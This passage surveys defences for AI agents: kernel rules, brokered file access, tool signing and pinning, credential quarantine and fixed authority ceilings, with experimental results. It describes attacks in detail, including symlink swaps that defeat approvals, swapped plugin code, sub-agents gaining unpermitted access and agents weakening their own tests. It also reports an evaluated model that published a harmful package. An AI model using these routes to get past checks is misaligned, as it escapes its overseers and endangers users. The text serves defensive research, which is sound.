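
```
source AGENT = exec "agent"
rule keep-payroll:
  block unlink "/accounts/payroll/**" if AGENT
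  because "Never delete payroll records."
```

The first line attaches the label AGENT to the agent's process when it starts. Every process that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, inherits the label. `unlink` is the kernel's term for deleting a file. If the extraction script starts a second program and that program tries to delete a payroll file, the kernel blocks the deletion, even though the harness had no information about either step.

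Labels also pass through files. A process that reads a file of access keys takes on that file's label, and a rule can then stop the process from connecting to an outside address. Other rules depend on the order of events. For example, a rule can let an agent commit a code change only if the tests have passed since the last edit.

A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" prevents the operation, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. An operator needs "block" for deletions because ending the process does not restore the file.

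Someone has to turn a firm's instructions into such rules. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,116 statements from the instruction files of 64 software projects. They found 1,127 rules that a computer could in principle check for compliance, but 73.6% of these depended on facts about the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests. They therefore have an agent write the kernel rules. The working agent must obey any rules loaded before it starts. It can add restrictions but cannot weaken existing ones. Its additions can help it behave well, but they don't protect against a compromised agent, which could leave them out.

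Zheng and colleagues tested the rules on 190 sequences of actions, 114 of which broke a rule. Some violations happened in a direct tool call, others inside a script or behind a file that looked harmless. With ActPlane, the agent ended up complying in 86 of the 114 cases, compared with 38 to 44 with three systems that check tool calls. Those three systems caught almost none of the violations behind harmless-looking files.

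ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, 17 of them because a model had written an overly broad rule. The three other systems each wrongly interfered with 24 to 28. A language model judged the outcomes, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The explanation in the "because" line made the agent much more likely to comply. When ActPlane refused operations without giving a reason, it detected almost as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% when ActPlane gave a reason.

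A second test used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent to do something harmful. Without protection, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful text in files and changes inside a separate service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had carried out safely without it.

ActPlane does not seem to interfere with ordinary programming. On 21 coding tasks, the score for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points, though Zheng and colleagues chose tasks with requirements the kernel could check. Replaying an agent's recorded work took 1.9% longer with 32 rules. Compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier load, took 6.5% longer with the same rules and at most 8.4% longer with 100 rules.

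When Toyoda and colleagues independently tested ActPlane on their 15 actions, it checked seven. It missed all seven tool calls and one message sent directly over the network because it had no check installed at those points. It also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried. The gateway and the harness had covered exactly the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, so the three together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

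ActPlane's rules about commands have the same weakness as denylists. A rule against recording changes with the version-control program `git` does not apply to a program that the agent writes to do the same job. Rules about files and connections still apply to that program.

### The gap between a name and an object

A check that looks only at file names can also fail. Suppose the agent is allowed to read `rates.txt` in its working folder but needs approval to read `bank-details.txt`. On most systems, `rates.txt` can be a link to `bank-details.txt`. The check then passes, and the operating system opens the bank details without approval.

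Resolving a symbolic link before checking permissions is not enough, because another program running at the same time can replace the file with a link after the check and before the operating system opens it. This gap between check and use is a decades-old problem, but it matters more with agents because an agent can both create the link and start the program that swaps it in.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, finds the same gap in five places in publicly disclosed flaws of coding agents.

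| What the check examines | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| The path of a file | The file that the operating system opens after following links |
| The text of a command | What the program does with all its options |
| The files in a project folder | Commands that a version-control program finds there and runs |
| The place where the agent writes a file | A program that an editor or another tool later runs from there |
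| The text of an approval | The request that runs, perhaps after the named file has changed |

A flaw in Claude Code let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Rashidi describes this flaw as a check-then-use race. He argues that threats involving MCP servers are part of the same problem, although researchers study them separately. Only two of the 39 papers in his survey deal mainly with the check-then-use gap.

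### One broker and one closed cell

Commey closes the gap by giving each session a broker and a closed cell, which is a sandbox for the agent's own process. Inside the cell, the agent can load its software, read its signing key and send requests to the broker, but it cannot open even the files in its own working folder. It has to go through the broker to access files, run programs or make network connections.

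A request to read `rates.txt` goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the broker a signed request, and the broker verifies that it comes from this cell and is not a repeat.
2. The broker follows any links, finds that the name leads to `bank-details.txt`, and records the number by which the file system identifies that file.
3. It applies the policy to `bank-details.txt`. Because that file needs approval, the reviewer sees a request to read the bank details and not a request to read exchange rates.
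4. If the reviewer agrees, the approval covers this file and this request, works once and expires after ten minutes.
5. The broker finds the file again and opens it one folder at a time, refusing any link on the way. If the file's number differs from the recorded one, the read fails.

Some files have several equally valid names, called hard links. The broker cannot determine the other names, so it requests approval before reading such a file.

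A script the agent writes runs in a second sandbox, which the broker builds from the same policy. The script cannot use the network or start other programs. It also cannot request approval, so the sandbox blocks any action the broker would have referred to a reviewer.

Binding the approval to the file matters even when the reviewer is careful. In an early version of Commey's system, an approval covered only the text of the request. An agent could get approval to read a harmless file, then point the same name at a secret one, and the approval would still match. Commey found eight flaws in his own software while testing it, seven of them gaps between a name and the object it referred to. Other developers of agent sandboxes have probably overlooked similar flaws.

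Commey tested the system with 74 attacks, 46 ordinary operations such as editing a file or running tests, and seven longer tasks that combined several operations.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Operations completed | Longer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
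| Broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Broker and cell | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The setup in the third row imitates the protection that commercial coding agents commonly use. It fails so often because its sandbox covers only the commands the agent starts, not the agent itself, and lets those commands read any file. The difference between the last two rows comes from ten attacks in which the agent's process acted directly instead of going through the broker. The two attacks that still succeeded sent a disguised secret to an address the policy allowed.

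The 14 attacks held for review failed only because nobody approved them. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks succeed, the largest increase from removing any single defence, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer. Ordinary operations produced eight approval requests, and a simulated reviewer granted them all. Commey did not study how well people would judge such requests.

The protection caused some operations and tasks to fail. The system could not complete a build that starts other programs, as many builds do, or set up a separate Python environment. It also refused to record all edited files in one step, because the agent might record different changes from the ones a reviewer had approved.

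The delays are small. A request to the broker takes about 4 milliseconds, and starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without the system. Commey tested a prototype that runs only on macOS, using one small Python project and scripted requests rather than a real agent. He designed the attacks himself, so other attackers may find routes that he did not consider.

The command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks in which the agent wrote a file that a tool outside the sandbox later ran. Commey's system blocked three of these and held five for review. It relies on a list of files that other tools are known to run, which resembles NVIDIA's ban on writing configuration files, but someone has to keep the list up to date. No such list can cover an ordinary test or build file that the agent edits as part of its job, and a developer who later runs that file runs the agent's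 code outside the sandbox.

### What each layer can observe

The results for Elba and CaMeL come from different tests than those for ActPlane and Commey's system, so they do not show which system is safest. Rashidi found that researchers across the field have almost never compared isolation and capability designs on a shared benchmark.

Elba's delay comes from extra calls to the model, each of which can take seconds, while the kernel and the broker add at most a few milliseconds to most operations. Refused work is a bigger drawback for Elba, CaMeL and Commey's system than any operating-system delay.

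Each approach also lacks information available to another. If the clerk's agent may send mail, a sandbox cannot distinguish the list of mismatches from a message dictated by a dishonest supplier. CaMeL can, because the message's tags show where its contents came from. But CaMeL cannot observe a program that the text-recognition tool starts, while the kernel can. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks in the harness with monitoring in the kernel. A second check above the kernel, such as a gateway, gives more detail about tool calls but does not cover the paths that only the kernel can observe.

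None of these layers can control what a request does once it reaches a remote service, so the firm has to limit those actions through the permissions of the account the agent uses.

| Layer | Arguments | Origin of data | Child processes | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each tool call | Yes, for calls that pass through the check | Only if the harness records it | No | The request, but not its effect |
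| CaMeL's interpreter | Yes, for every tool call in the plan | Yes, for each value in the plan | No, once a tool starts an outside program | The request and the origin of its contents, but not its effect |
| Elba's types and run-time checks | Yes, for every function the program may use | Yes, if the developer's types or labels record it | Sub-agents, but not processes that outside programs start | The request, but not its effect |
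| ActPlane in the kernel | File paths, commands and network addresses, but not the meaning of a tool call | Which labelled files and addresses may have influenced a process, but not which value came from where | Yes, at the points where it has a check | The address, but neither the contents nor the effect |
| Commey's broker and cell | Yes, with file names resolved to the actual files | Only whether the agent itself wrote a file | The sandbox prevents programs from starting any | The address and contents of the request, but not disguised secrets or its effect |

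## Checking a new tool before it is loaded

A sandbox limits what the extraction script can do on each run. Loading the script into the agent's list of tools is a separate decision, because other agents could then use it for work the clerk never saw. No administrator installs the script, so the harness has to make that decision, based on evidence about that exact script.

### From a written file to an available tool

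Suppose the clerk's agent has finished the script and wants to keep it for October. The harness could take it through seven steps.

1. Identify the file. The harness copies the script, and any other agent-made file it loads, to a store where the agent cannot write. It then computes a hash of the contents.
2. Record the origin. The harness notes which agent and model wrote the script, for which task, and what the agent had read by then, including the stranger's help page.
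3. Test and analyse the stored copy. A test compares its totals for ten known invoices, and an analysis program lists the files and addresses it uses.
4. Assign permissions. The script may read the current month's invoices and write to a temporary folder.
5. Sign. Someone with the right to approve tools signs the hash, the origin record, the test results and the permissions together.
6. Register. The harness adds the script to the tools that agents can load, and from then on runs only the stored copy.
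7. Withdraw. If the script turns out to be faulty, the operator removes the entry and the harness refuses to load it.

If the operator signed the script before assigning permissions, anyone able to edit the register could give the script wider permissions without invalidating the signature. If the tests ran on the agent's working copy, the agent could change the script between testing and registration.

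### What a hash, a signature and a provenance record prove

Changing a single character of a file changes its SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files have the same contents, but not what those contents do. If the lines from the help page send invoices to an outside address, the hash is computed with those lines included, and an identical copy of the file will still match.

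A signature shows that someone with access to a private key signed the exact contents, but not that the signer read them. Zhou (2026) also points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run a different program from the one it declared and sign the result, which will pass every signature check.

A provenance record lists who or what wrote a file, when, and from which inputs. Its quality depends on the component that keeps it. The harness can list every page it gave the model, but not which page influenced a particular line of the file.

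All three could be correct for a script that leaks invoices. The provenance record is still the most useful here because it shows that the agent had read a stranger's page.

### Comparing the loaded files with the approved version

Plugin marketplaces review one version of a plugin and pin it by recording a hash, an identifier computed from that version's contents. *Plugin4Shell*, a report that the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, describes how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's source repository could get different code installed while the agent reported that it had installed the approved version.

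Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Altered code could therefore reach a long-installed plugin without any action by the user, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that to fix this, the agent has to identify the files it received and stop unless they match the pin. AIR argues that no marketplace can guarantee this check, because the agent fetches the files itself. AIR has a commercial interest because it sells products for securing plugins, but its argument holds because only the machine that loads the files can compare them with the pin.

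AIR reported the fault to the vendors in June. Version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and version 0.146.0 of Codex contain fixes. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it and direct its users to a newer agent, Antigravity. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its own platform blocks the technique. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, as ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports.

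A harness could make the same mistake with the extraction script by running any file with the approved name. Before each run, it has to compute the hash of the copy it is about to run.

### Tying test results to stated obligations

A passed test is hard to use as evidence until somebody states what it should establish. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, starts from obligations, the properties that a change to a program must preserve. The evidence consists of results from earlier work, such as passed tests and type checks, and a set of rules states what follows from what. Starting with a selection of evidence S, a program applies the rules until they yield nothing new. Call the result Cn(S), and let R be the set of obligations. The selection is sufficient if

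R ⊆ Cn(S)

An "assurance envelope" is the cheapest sufficient selection.

The firm might set two obligations for the extraction script: the totals are right, and no invoice leaves the machine. The test on ten invoices supports the first, at least for similar invoices. The second needs evidence both that the sandbox blocks every connection and that the script runs only in the sandbox. If the agent submits only the test, the second obligation has no support and the harness should refuse to load the script.

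Goswami drew small graphs of this kind by hand from the results of earlier coding-agent projects. For one Rust program, a change to local behaviour needed two pieces of evidence. A change that also affected the order of events needed a third, from a check of 781 event sequences. Another version of the program had failed that check, so its evidence supported only the first kind of change. A version of the game Pong passed all 21 existing tests but broke a requirement, added later, on how steeply the ball could travel.

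A larger test used 249 artificial graphs with 267 tasks. Goswami compared the full method with a simpler one that treats each part of a required combination as enough by itself. The simpler method wrongly reported support in all 135 tasks in the four groups that relied on combinations. Goswami acknowledges that it was bound to fail there, but a checklist with one tick per test has the same weakness. The full method found a provably optimal selection for 234 tasks, proved that no selection would work for 30, and ran out of time on the other three.

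People supplied all the obligations and rules, so any obligation they missed goes unchecked. Goswami also did not test whether agents do better work with the selected evidence. The selection that takes the least reading suits an agent that must limit its rereading, but a firm deciding whether to load a tool may want two independent checks of the same property.

Some obligations also cannot be tested reliably. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that scanners often miss harmful instructions written as ordinary prose. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

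### Who could sign a tool that an agent wrote

At least four parties could sign an agent-made script, and each signature would mean something different.

| Signer | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, with its own key | Which agent submitted the script | Whether hostile text influenced the agent |
| The harness | The session the script came from and the inputs the harness recorded | Whether the script is fit for use |
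| A testing service | This version passed the listed tests | Anything the tests did not cover |
| An operator or reviewer | A person with authority accepted the script and its permissions | How closely that person looked |

The first three signatures provide evidence, and the fourth records a decision. If the agent can reach the clerk's key through the clerk's account, that key is a poor choice for any of the four, because the agent could then approve its own script in the clerk's name.

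Zhou requires fresh authorisation from a human or an organisation for any change to an agent's own set of tools, though an agent may issue a certificate to a sub-agent under tighter limits than its own. To avoid repeated approval requests, the operator could sign a rule in advance, for example that the harness may register any script that passes its tests, has no network access and was generated only from trusted inputs. The extraction script would fail the last condition, so a person would decide whether to register it.

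### Signed tool definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) adds signatures to the tool definitions that MCP servers send to agents. In the version of MCP the paper examined, a definition carried no proof of who wrote it. An untrusted server could therefore offer a document scanner with the same name, description and claimed maker as a trusted one, and the user would see two identical entries.

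Under the extension, the provider signs each tool definition, including the tool's version, input and output formats, and required permissions. The client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, checks the signature with the provider's public key and then compares the definition with the one the user approved earlier.

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
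| A tool it has not met before | Asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| The same version with different contents | Logs possible tampering and asks the user |
| An older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy |
| The same version with the same contents | Accepts the tool |

Two of these answers look too lenient. If a version is meant to be immutable, the client could refuse any altered copy. The published procedure also stores an older version as approved unless the implementer adds a rule against it, so a version with a known flaw could return under a valid signature.

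In one attack that Bhatt and colleagues want to prevent, the provider of a wallpaper tool changes the program on its server weeks after the user has approved the tool. The program then also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. As a defence, the tool's signed definition can include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. But the provider could add the document search without changing the contract or the signed definition, and the client would find nothing wrong. Denying the tool access to the documents folder would stop this attack. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the extension is feasible, but they published no measurements of how well it works.

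### When the declaration stays the same and the program changes

Zhou binds an agent's certificate to everything the agent can call. For each tool, the certificate's manifest contains a name, a version, a hash h and the tool's permissions P. A single hash then covers the whole list:

H = SHA-256({(name₁, version₁, h₁, P₁), …, (nameₙ, versionₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)})

A verifier recomputes H at run time and grants access only if it matches the value in the certificate. Because H includes the permissions, nobody can widen them under the old certificate, even if the tool has not changed.

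How much this proves depends on h. For a tool with published source code, h is a hash of the code, so changing the code changes H. For a closed tool on someone else's server, the verifier has no code to hash, so h covers only the tool's public name, version and API format. The firm's accounting service could replace its whole program without changing H, as Zhou acknowledges.

The proposed additional check is to repeat recorded requests and compare the new answers with the old ones. Zhou calculates how much such checks can show when someone may have replaced a model, and the same arithmetic applies to a remote tool. If a share p of requests would now get a different answer, n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 matching answers, one can be 99% confident that p is below about 4.5%. A service that alters only one supplier's payments could easily change a smaller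 share of answers than that.

Comparing answers can also miss a service that returns the right answer while sending a copy of the request elsewhere, and it can wrongly flag an exchange-rate service whose answers differ only because rates have changed. The firm therefore has to limit what it sends to a closed service.

In Zhou's own tests with five agents, the checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute. They caught all seven staged attacks, including one that replaced a tool's code, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. None of the attacks involved a closed tool that changed while its description stayed the same.

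Agent-made scripts fit this scheme badly. If the manifest lists each script as a tool, one new script changes H and cuts the agent off from every protected credential until somebody authorises the new list. If the agent instead runs its scripts through a general tool for executing code, H never changes, whatever the scripts do. Zhou recommends a sandbox or constant monitoring for general tools. To reduce renewals, Zhou also suggests approving a range of versions, such as any release in the 2.x series. But that would approve code nobody has written yet, which is the risk that pinning is meant to remove.

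### Withdrawing a tool

Both designs let an authority revoke an approval. In one variant of the extension by Bhatt and colleagues, a central identity provider issues the tool's credentials and can revoke them. Zhou's verifier checks for revocation before it grants access, and short-lived certificates expire automatically.

An agent can rewrite a banned script, and adding even a space gives the new file a different hash, so a ban on the old hash does not apply to it. Searching the provenance records works better. If the fault came from the help page, the operator can find every tool whose recorded inputs include that page, withdraw them all and block the page.

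After an entry is removed from the register, an agent that has already loaded the skill still has its text in the current session, so the harness has to end that session. Any account the tool opened with an outside service also keeps working until somebody closes it.

### Accounts and credentials obtained during a task

Suppose the firm allows the agent to sign up for a free text-recognition service, and the service returns an access key. The firm has authorised the sign-up, but it does not yet know what the key gives access to.

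*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A purchase that delivered the restricted machine could have the same records. The paper uses this to prove that a monitor with access only to the transaction cannot reliably decide whether the agent may use the result.

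A spending limit does not restrict free resources, so an agent could enrol four free workers under four names when the task allows one. Refunds are also misleading, because the credential may still work after the money is returned.

The proposed design divides an acquisition into six stages. The agent proposes the acquisition, a broker reserves the money or other limited resource, and the broker sends the order. Whatever comes back goes into quarantine, where the agent cannot use it. A separate component then uses the provider's records to establish what the resource can do. The broker decides whether to activate the resource only after this check, taking into account everything the task already holds. For example, a policy might let the agent have an account that reads sensitive data or one that publishes to the web, but never both. Checking each account alone would miss the combination.

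After activation, the agent receives a reference to the resource but never the credential. Each later use goes through the broker, which runs another check.

The rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test that started containers through MCP, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. The researchers prepared all these cases themselves. They also audited 32 units of material from five sources, but no single unit contained all the information needed for an activation decision. The design does not activate a resource when information is missing, so a firm that adopted it today might find many ordinary accounts stuck in quarantine.

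This design covers installing an ordinary tool only if the installation creates an account, a credential or something similar. The extraction script would go through the seven steps above, and any account it opened would need its own activation.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows why the new account matters. During a security evaluation whose isolation had failed, one of its models registered an account with a public registry of Python packages and published a harmful package there. Trent reports that the package ran on 15 real systems. An activation check could have left that account unusable, but only if a broker had handled the sign-up. The design depends on every acquisition going through the broker, so the firm also has to block the agent's direct access to outside sign-up pages.

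## What authority a new tool or a changed agent may hold

Checking the extraction script before October determines which version the harness may offer to agents. It does not determine how much authority the script should have when it runs, or whether the clerk's agent should keep its own authority once it has the script. After a month of saving skills and notes, an agent may behave differently from the one the clerk authorised, but its permissions usually stay the same.

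### What current systems permit

Nine of the 11 coding harnesses in *Harness Engineering* support skills, and the study found some skills that agents had written. *CacheRouter* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that registers such skills automatically, designed mainly to save money. Model providers charge much less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request, and changing the list of tools near the start loses the discount. The main model therefore always gets the same short list of tools. One of these tools passes the task to a second model, the router, which searches all registered tools, runs one and returns the result.

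When the agent writes a new skill, the system puts it in a separate package. A gateway program finds the file, works out its arguments from the source code and registers it without a restart. The main model never receives the skill's description, but the router can run the skill as soon as a request seems to match it.

An operator can restrict the router with a blacklist and an optional whitelist. The blacklist is little help against new skills, because nobody can list a skill the agent has not yet written. An empty whitelist restricts nothing. If the operator fills it in, a new skill stays unavailable until somebody adds its name. Adding the name serves as approval, but the agent could later change the code behind that name.

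*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng et al., 2026) presents InstrMCP, which connects coding agents to laboratory instruments. An agent can define a new tool during an experiment by supplying a Python function, a list of its parameters and a description for the model. The server makes the tool available immediately and reloads it after a restart.

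The same three consent tiers apply to new and built-in tools. In safe mode, the agent can only read. In unsafe mode, it can also run code that changes instrument settings, but a scientist must approve each operation. Dangerous mode approves everything automatically. In every mode, a scanner looks for suspicious code, such as commands that start other programs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the scanner against attackers and that disguised code could get past it.

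Treating all tools alike prevents an agent from avoiding the consent dialog by writing its own tool. It does not provide least privilege, however, because a tool written to read one thermometer can also reach every other connected instrument. The scanner looks for code that escapes from the notebook, so it would probably pass a tool that used ordinary commands to set a magnet to the wrong field. A scientist might notice this in unsafe mode but would have no chance to do so in dangerous mode. Cai and colleagues used dangerous mode for their benchmark, with simulated instruments, and cleared all saved tools before each task.

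OpenCode's sub-agents inherit only their parent's deny rules, so a child can gain access that its parent lacks. If the parent lacks a permission merely because no rule grants it, or has to ask the user first, a child whose own rules allow the operation can carry it out. For example, if the clerk's agent may read invoices but no rule grants it web access, it could start a sub-agent that has web access and so gain access that the clerk never granted.

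### A ceiling that only the user can raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes a way to keep a grant in force while the agent changes. It counts the harness, memory, tools and sub-agents as part of the agent, along with the model. When the user issues a grant, the grant fixes three things:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all protected effects that the grant can ever allow. Each effect combines a kind of operation with the resources it touches, such as updating a named branch of a code project.
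- The initial active authority, P₀, is the part of B that the agent can use at the start.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

As the work proceeds, the harness can propose a different active authority. A monitor outside the agent's control then calculates the new active authority, P:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

The monitor always accepts a proposal that only removes permissions. Any other proposal, including one that swaps one permission for another, needs a kind of evidence that the grant specifies, such as a passed test. Progent similarly requires approval to widen a policy. Here, no evidence can extend P beyond B, and only a new grant from the user can replace B.

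The transition envelope is a separate check. If the agent changes in a way the envelope does not list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within B. For example, if a provider replaces the model behind the agent, the ceiling still limits the new model's effects, but the user never agreed to let that model act.

The paper identifies six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date.

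| What changes | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's control | A new model, skill or saved memory | Assess the agent again; continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Its tools and access | A new tool, credential or network connection | Recalculate the active authority |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Limit the sub-agent to its part of the task |
| The phase of the task | Moving from drafting a message to sending it | Use different active authority for each phase |
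| The origin of its instructions | Text from a web page saved to memory | Record the origin; review actions with serious effects |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox or approval policy | Stop until someone outside the agent authorises the change |

Approving each kind of change separately may not be enough. The paper gives the example of an agent that adds a software package and then edits a configuration file. The envelope may permit both changes, but together they could open a network connection. The paper leaves this problem unsolved and recommends calculating what the agent can do after each change instead of relying on the envelope alone.

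### A coding agent that changes its tests and then publishes

Suppose a developer at the firm asks a coding agent to fix a wrong total in the invoice program. B allows the agent to read the project, edit its source code, run tests on the local machine and update a branch called `fix-totals`. P₀ allows all of this except updating the branch, which the agent may do only after a separate build server has tested the fix. The envelope allows the agent to replace test tools and move from testing to publishing.

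| Event | Proposed authority | Active authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | Read, edit, test locally | Read, edit, test locally | The agent corrects the code |
| The agent replaces the local test script with one that reports to an outside service | Read, edit, test locally, send results outside | Read, edit, test locally | The monitor refuses to run the new script, because it needs the network |
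| The agent restores the old script, the build server's tests pass, and the agent moves on to publishing | Read, update `fix-totals`, update `main` | Read, update `fix-totals` | The agent can publish to the first branch but not the second |
| The provider replaces the model | Unchanged | None | The monitor suspends the grant, because the envelope does not cover this change |

The new test script increases the authority needed for the same job. If the developer wants to use the outside service, the grant has to be replaced with one that has a higher ceiling. Changing tools can also reduce the authority needed, for instance if the agent replaces an online check with a local one.

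When the agent moves on to publishing, its model, memory and tools stay the same, but its next action will affect other people's work and may be hard to reverse. Zhou's certificate would still be valid because it is tied to the agent's list of tools, which has not changed. This is why the ceiling model treats the phase of a task as part of what the user authorised.

### Why no effect can exceed the ceiling

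The paper's non-amplification theorem states that, however the agent changes, any protected effect it produces falls within at least one ceiling the user has issued. For an action a, let Req(a) be the monitor's verified upper bound on the effects a requests, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects a actually has when the agent is in state S. The short form of the theorem has four assumptions.

1. Complete mediation: every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has admitted.
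2. Sound requests: whenever the monitor admits an action, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).
3. Containment: the active authority of every agent and sub-agent lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
4. Monitor integrity: the agent cannot change the monitor or the grants it stores.

To prove the theorem, take any protected effect. By the first assumption, it comes from some admitted action a, under a grant with active authority P and ceiling B. The second assumption places the effect in Req(a). The fourth ensures that the monitor applied its rule, which admits an action only if Req(a) ⊆ P. The third gives P ⊆ B. Therefore

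Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

and the effect lies within the ceiling. The same argument covers every admitted action, including those of sub-agents.

The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the result. Containment for the agent itself follows from the rule that calculates P. For sub-agents, containment requires a rule that prevents a child from having more authority than its parent, and OpenCode's inheritance rule does not guarantee this.

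Sound requests are the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose the harness loads the new test script without updating the monitor's information. The monitor still treats the action as a local test and admits it, but the script sends the results outside. Every further run adds another effect beyond the ceiling. The paper uses a similar case to show that the guarantee fails if the monitor's information understates what the agent can do. A system like CacheRouter, which reloads tools while it is running, would therefore have to update that information before running a new version.

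Telling the monitor about a new script right away is not enough if the monitor cannot determine what the script will do. A sandbox that blocks network access makes the script's effects easier to predict, because the monitor can rule out network effects without understanding the code.

The theorem also does not cover whether an action serves the user's purpose. An agent could delete half the source code through permitted edits and stay within B. The paper suggests separately checking whether each action fits the goal. That check may need a judgement about meaning, but the limit on effects does not depend on that judgement.

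### Why a good record cannot raise the ceiling

Some guidance for firms recommends giving an agent more autonomy as it proves itself. The fixed-ceiling model allows this below the ceiling B, but the agent's record cannot raise B, partly because the agent often produces that record itself. Test results, error rates and task histories commonly come from the same session that would receive wider access, and a compromised coding agent could weaken its tests to make them pass.

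Even if the record is honest, fifty successful fixes are evidence that the agent can program, but not that it would resist a hostile instruction in the fifty-first project. Programming skill also gives no protection if the agent installs a package whose installation script runs someone else's code.

If an agent's performance could raise its ceiling B, B would no longer describe the worst case. For example, suppose an agent has three levels of autonomy, the last without restrictions, and can earn each promotion through its own results. An attacker can make the agent earn its way up, so even while it is at the first level, nothing limits the authority the attacker could eventually obtain. If B is fixed, completely false evidence can at most raise the agent's current authority P to B, which the user has already accepted.

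The paper's method for working out what an agent could reach below B starts with P₀, adds any authority for which the agent could produce the required evidence using what it already has, and repeats until nothing new can be added. In the coding example, the agent cannot forge the build server's result, but it can get a genuine one by writing code that passes the tests. An attacker who controls the agent could therefore reach the `fix-totals` branch. Requiring the developer's signature as well would keep the branch out of reach until the developer signed, provided the agent could not use the developer's key.

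Below B, evidence too weak for a security limit can still keep an unreliable agent from getting access it would probably misuse by accident. But if an agent keeps every permission it earns, its access will tend to rise to B and stay there. The paper therefore recommends removing permissions the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. The agent can earn them again, so this reduces its usual access but not its worst-case access.

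The paper acknowledges that it contains no measurements, including of how often real agents outgrow their grants or how much work the checks would interrupt. It proposes repeating tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways, then counting how many old grants remain valid, how many later actions go beyond what the user authorised, how many harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to authorise the agent again. It also gives no general method for choosing the ceiling B, which offers little protection if set too high and repeatedly stops useful work if set too low.

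### What happened when agents asked to unlock a door

Zhan, Li and colleagues built and tested a related design, Edge SkillGuard, for agents that control devices such as locks and sirens (*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, 2026). It is a different system from Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard. Edge SkillGuard keeps an agent's instructions in one file, which the agent may rewrite, and the rules for using the device in another.

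In the main experiment, a model controlled a front door and received requests from other agents. A request might include an unsupported claim, such as that someone had confirmed the resident was home. The policy set seven conditions. Four concerned a permit, which had to come from a trusted agent, name the sender, cover this door and match the current version of the system's state. The other three required that an accepted source report the resident's presence, that the reading be less than 30 seconds old, and that the house not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

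Zhan and colleagues tested four open-weight models, running two of them both with and without extended reasoning. The 9,510 episodes included authorised requests and repeated runs. The main comparison used 720 unauthorised requests for each kind of guidance.

| Guidance | Unauthorised requests executed | Range across the six configurations | Authorised requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
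| No rule | 87.1% | 45.8–100% | 0.8% |
| One line: confirm that the resident is home | 90.8% | 82.5–100% | 3.6% |
| The full policy in prose, with a tool for reading the house's state | 25.4% | 6.7–88.3% | 17.2% |
| A separate model that checks each request | 17.8% | 2.5–47.5% | 8.6% |

The one-line rule offered almost no protection. With it, Mistral Small executed all unauthorised requests, up from 45.8%, while the average for the other five configurations fell from about 95% to 89%.

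With the full policy, models made 183 wrongful unlocks, and in 177 of them the model had first read the state that should have led it to refuse. Models were more likely to accept a wrong value if it was nearly right. They accepted 69% of values that differed only in capital letters, such as "Phone" for "phone", but 14% of clearly different values.

Edge SkillGuard instead uses a conventional program that compares the values exactly and never reads the message's free text. When Zhan and colleagues ran the study's requests through it, it refused all 5,550 unauthorised ones and admitted all 3,960 authorised ones. This shows that the program applies its policy correctly, but not that the policy is good, because the same policy determined which requests counted as authorised.

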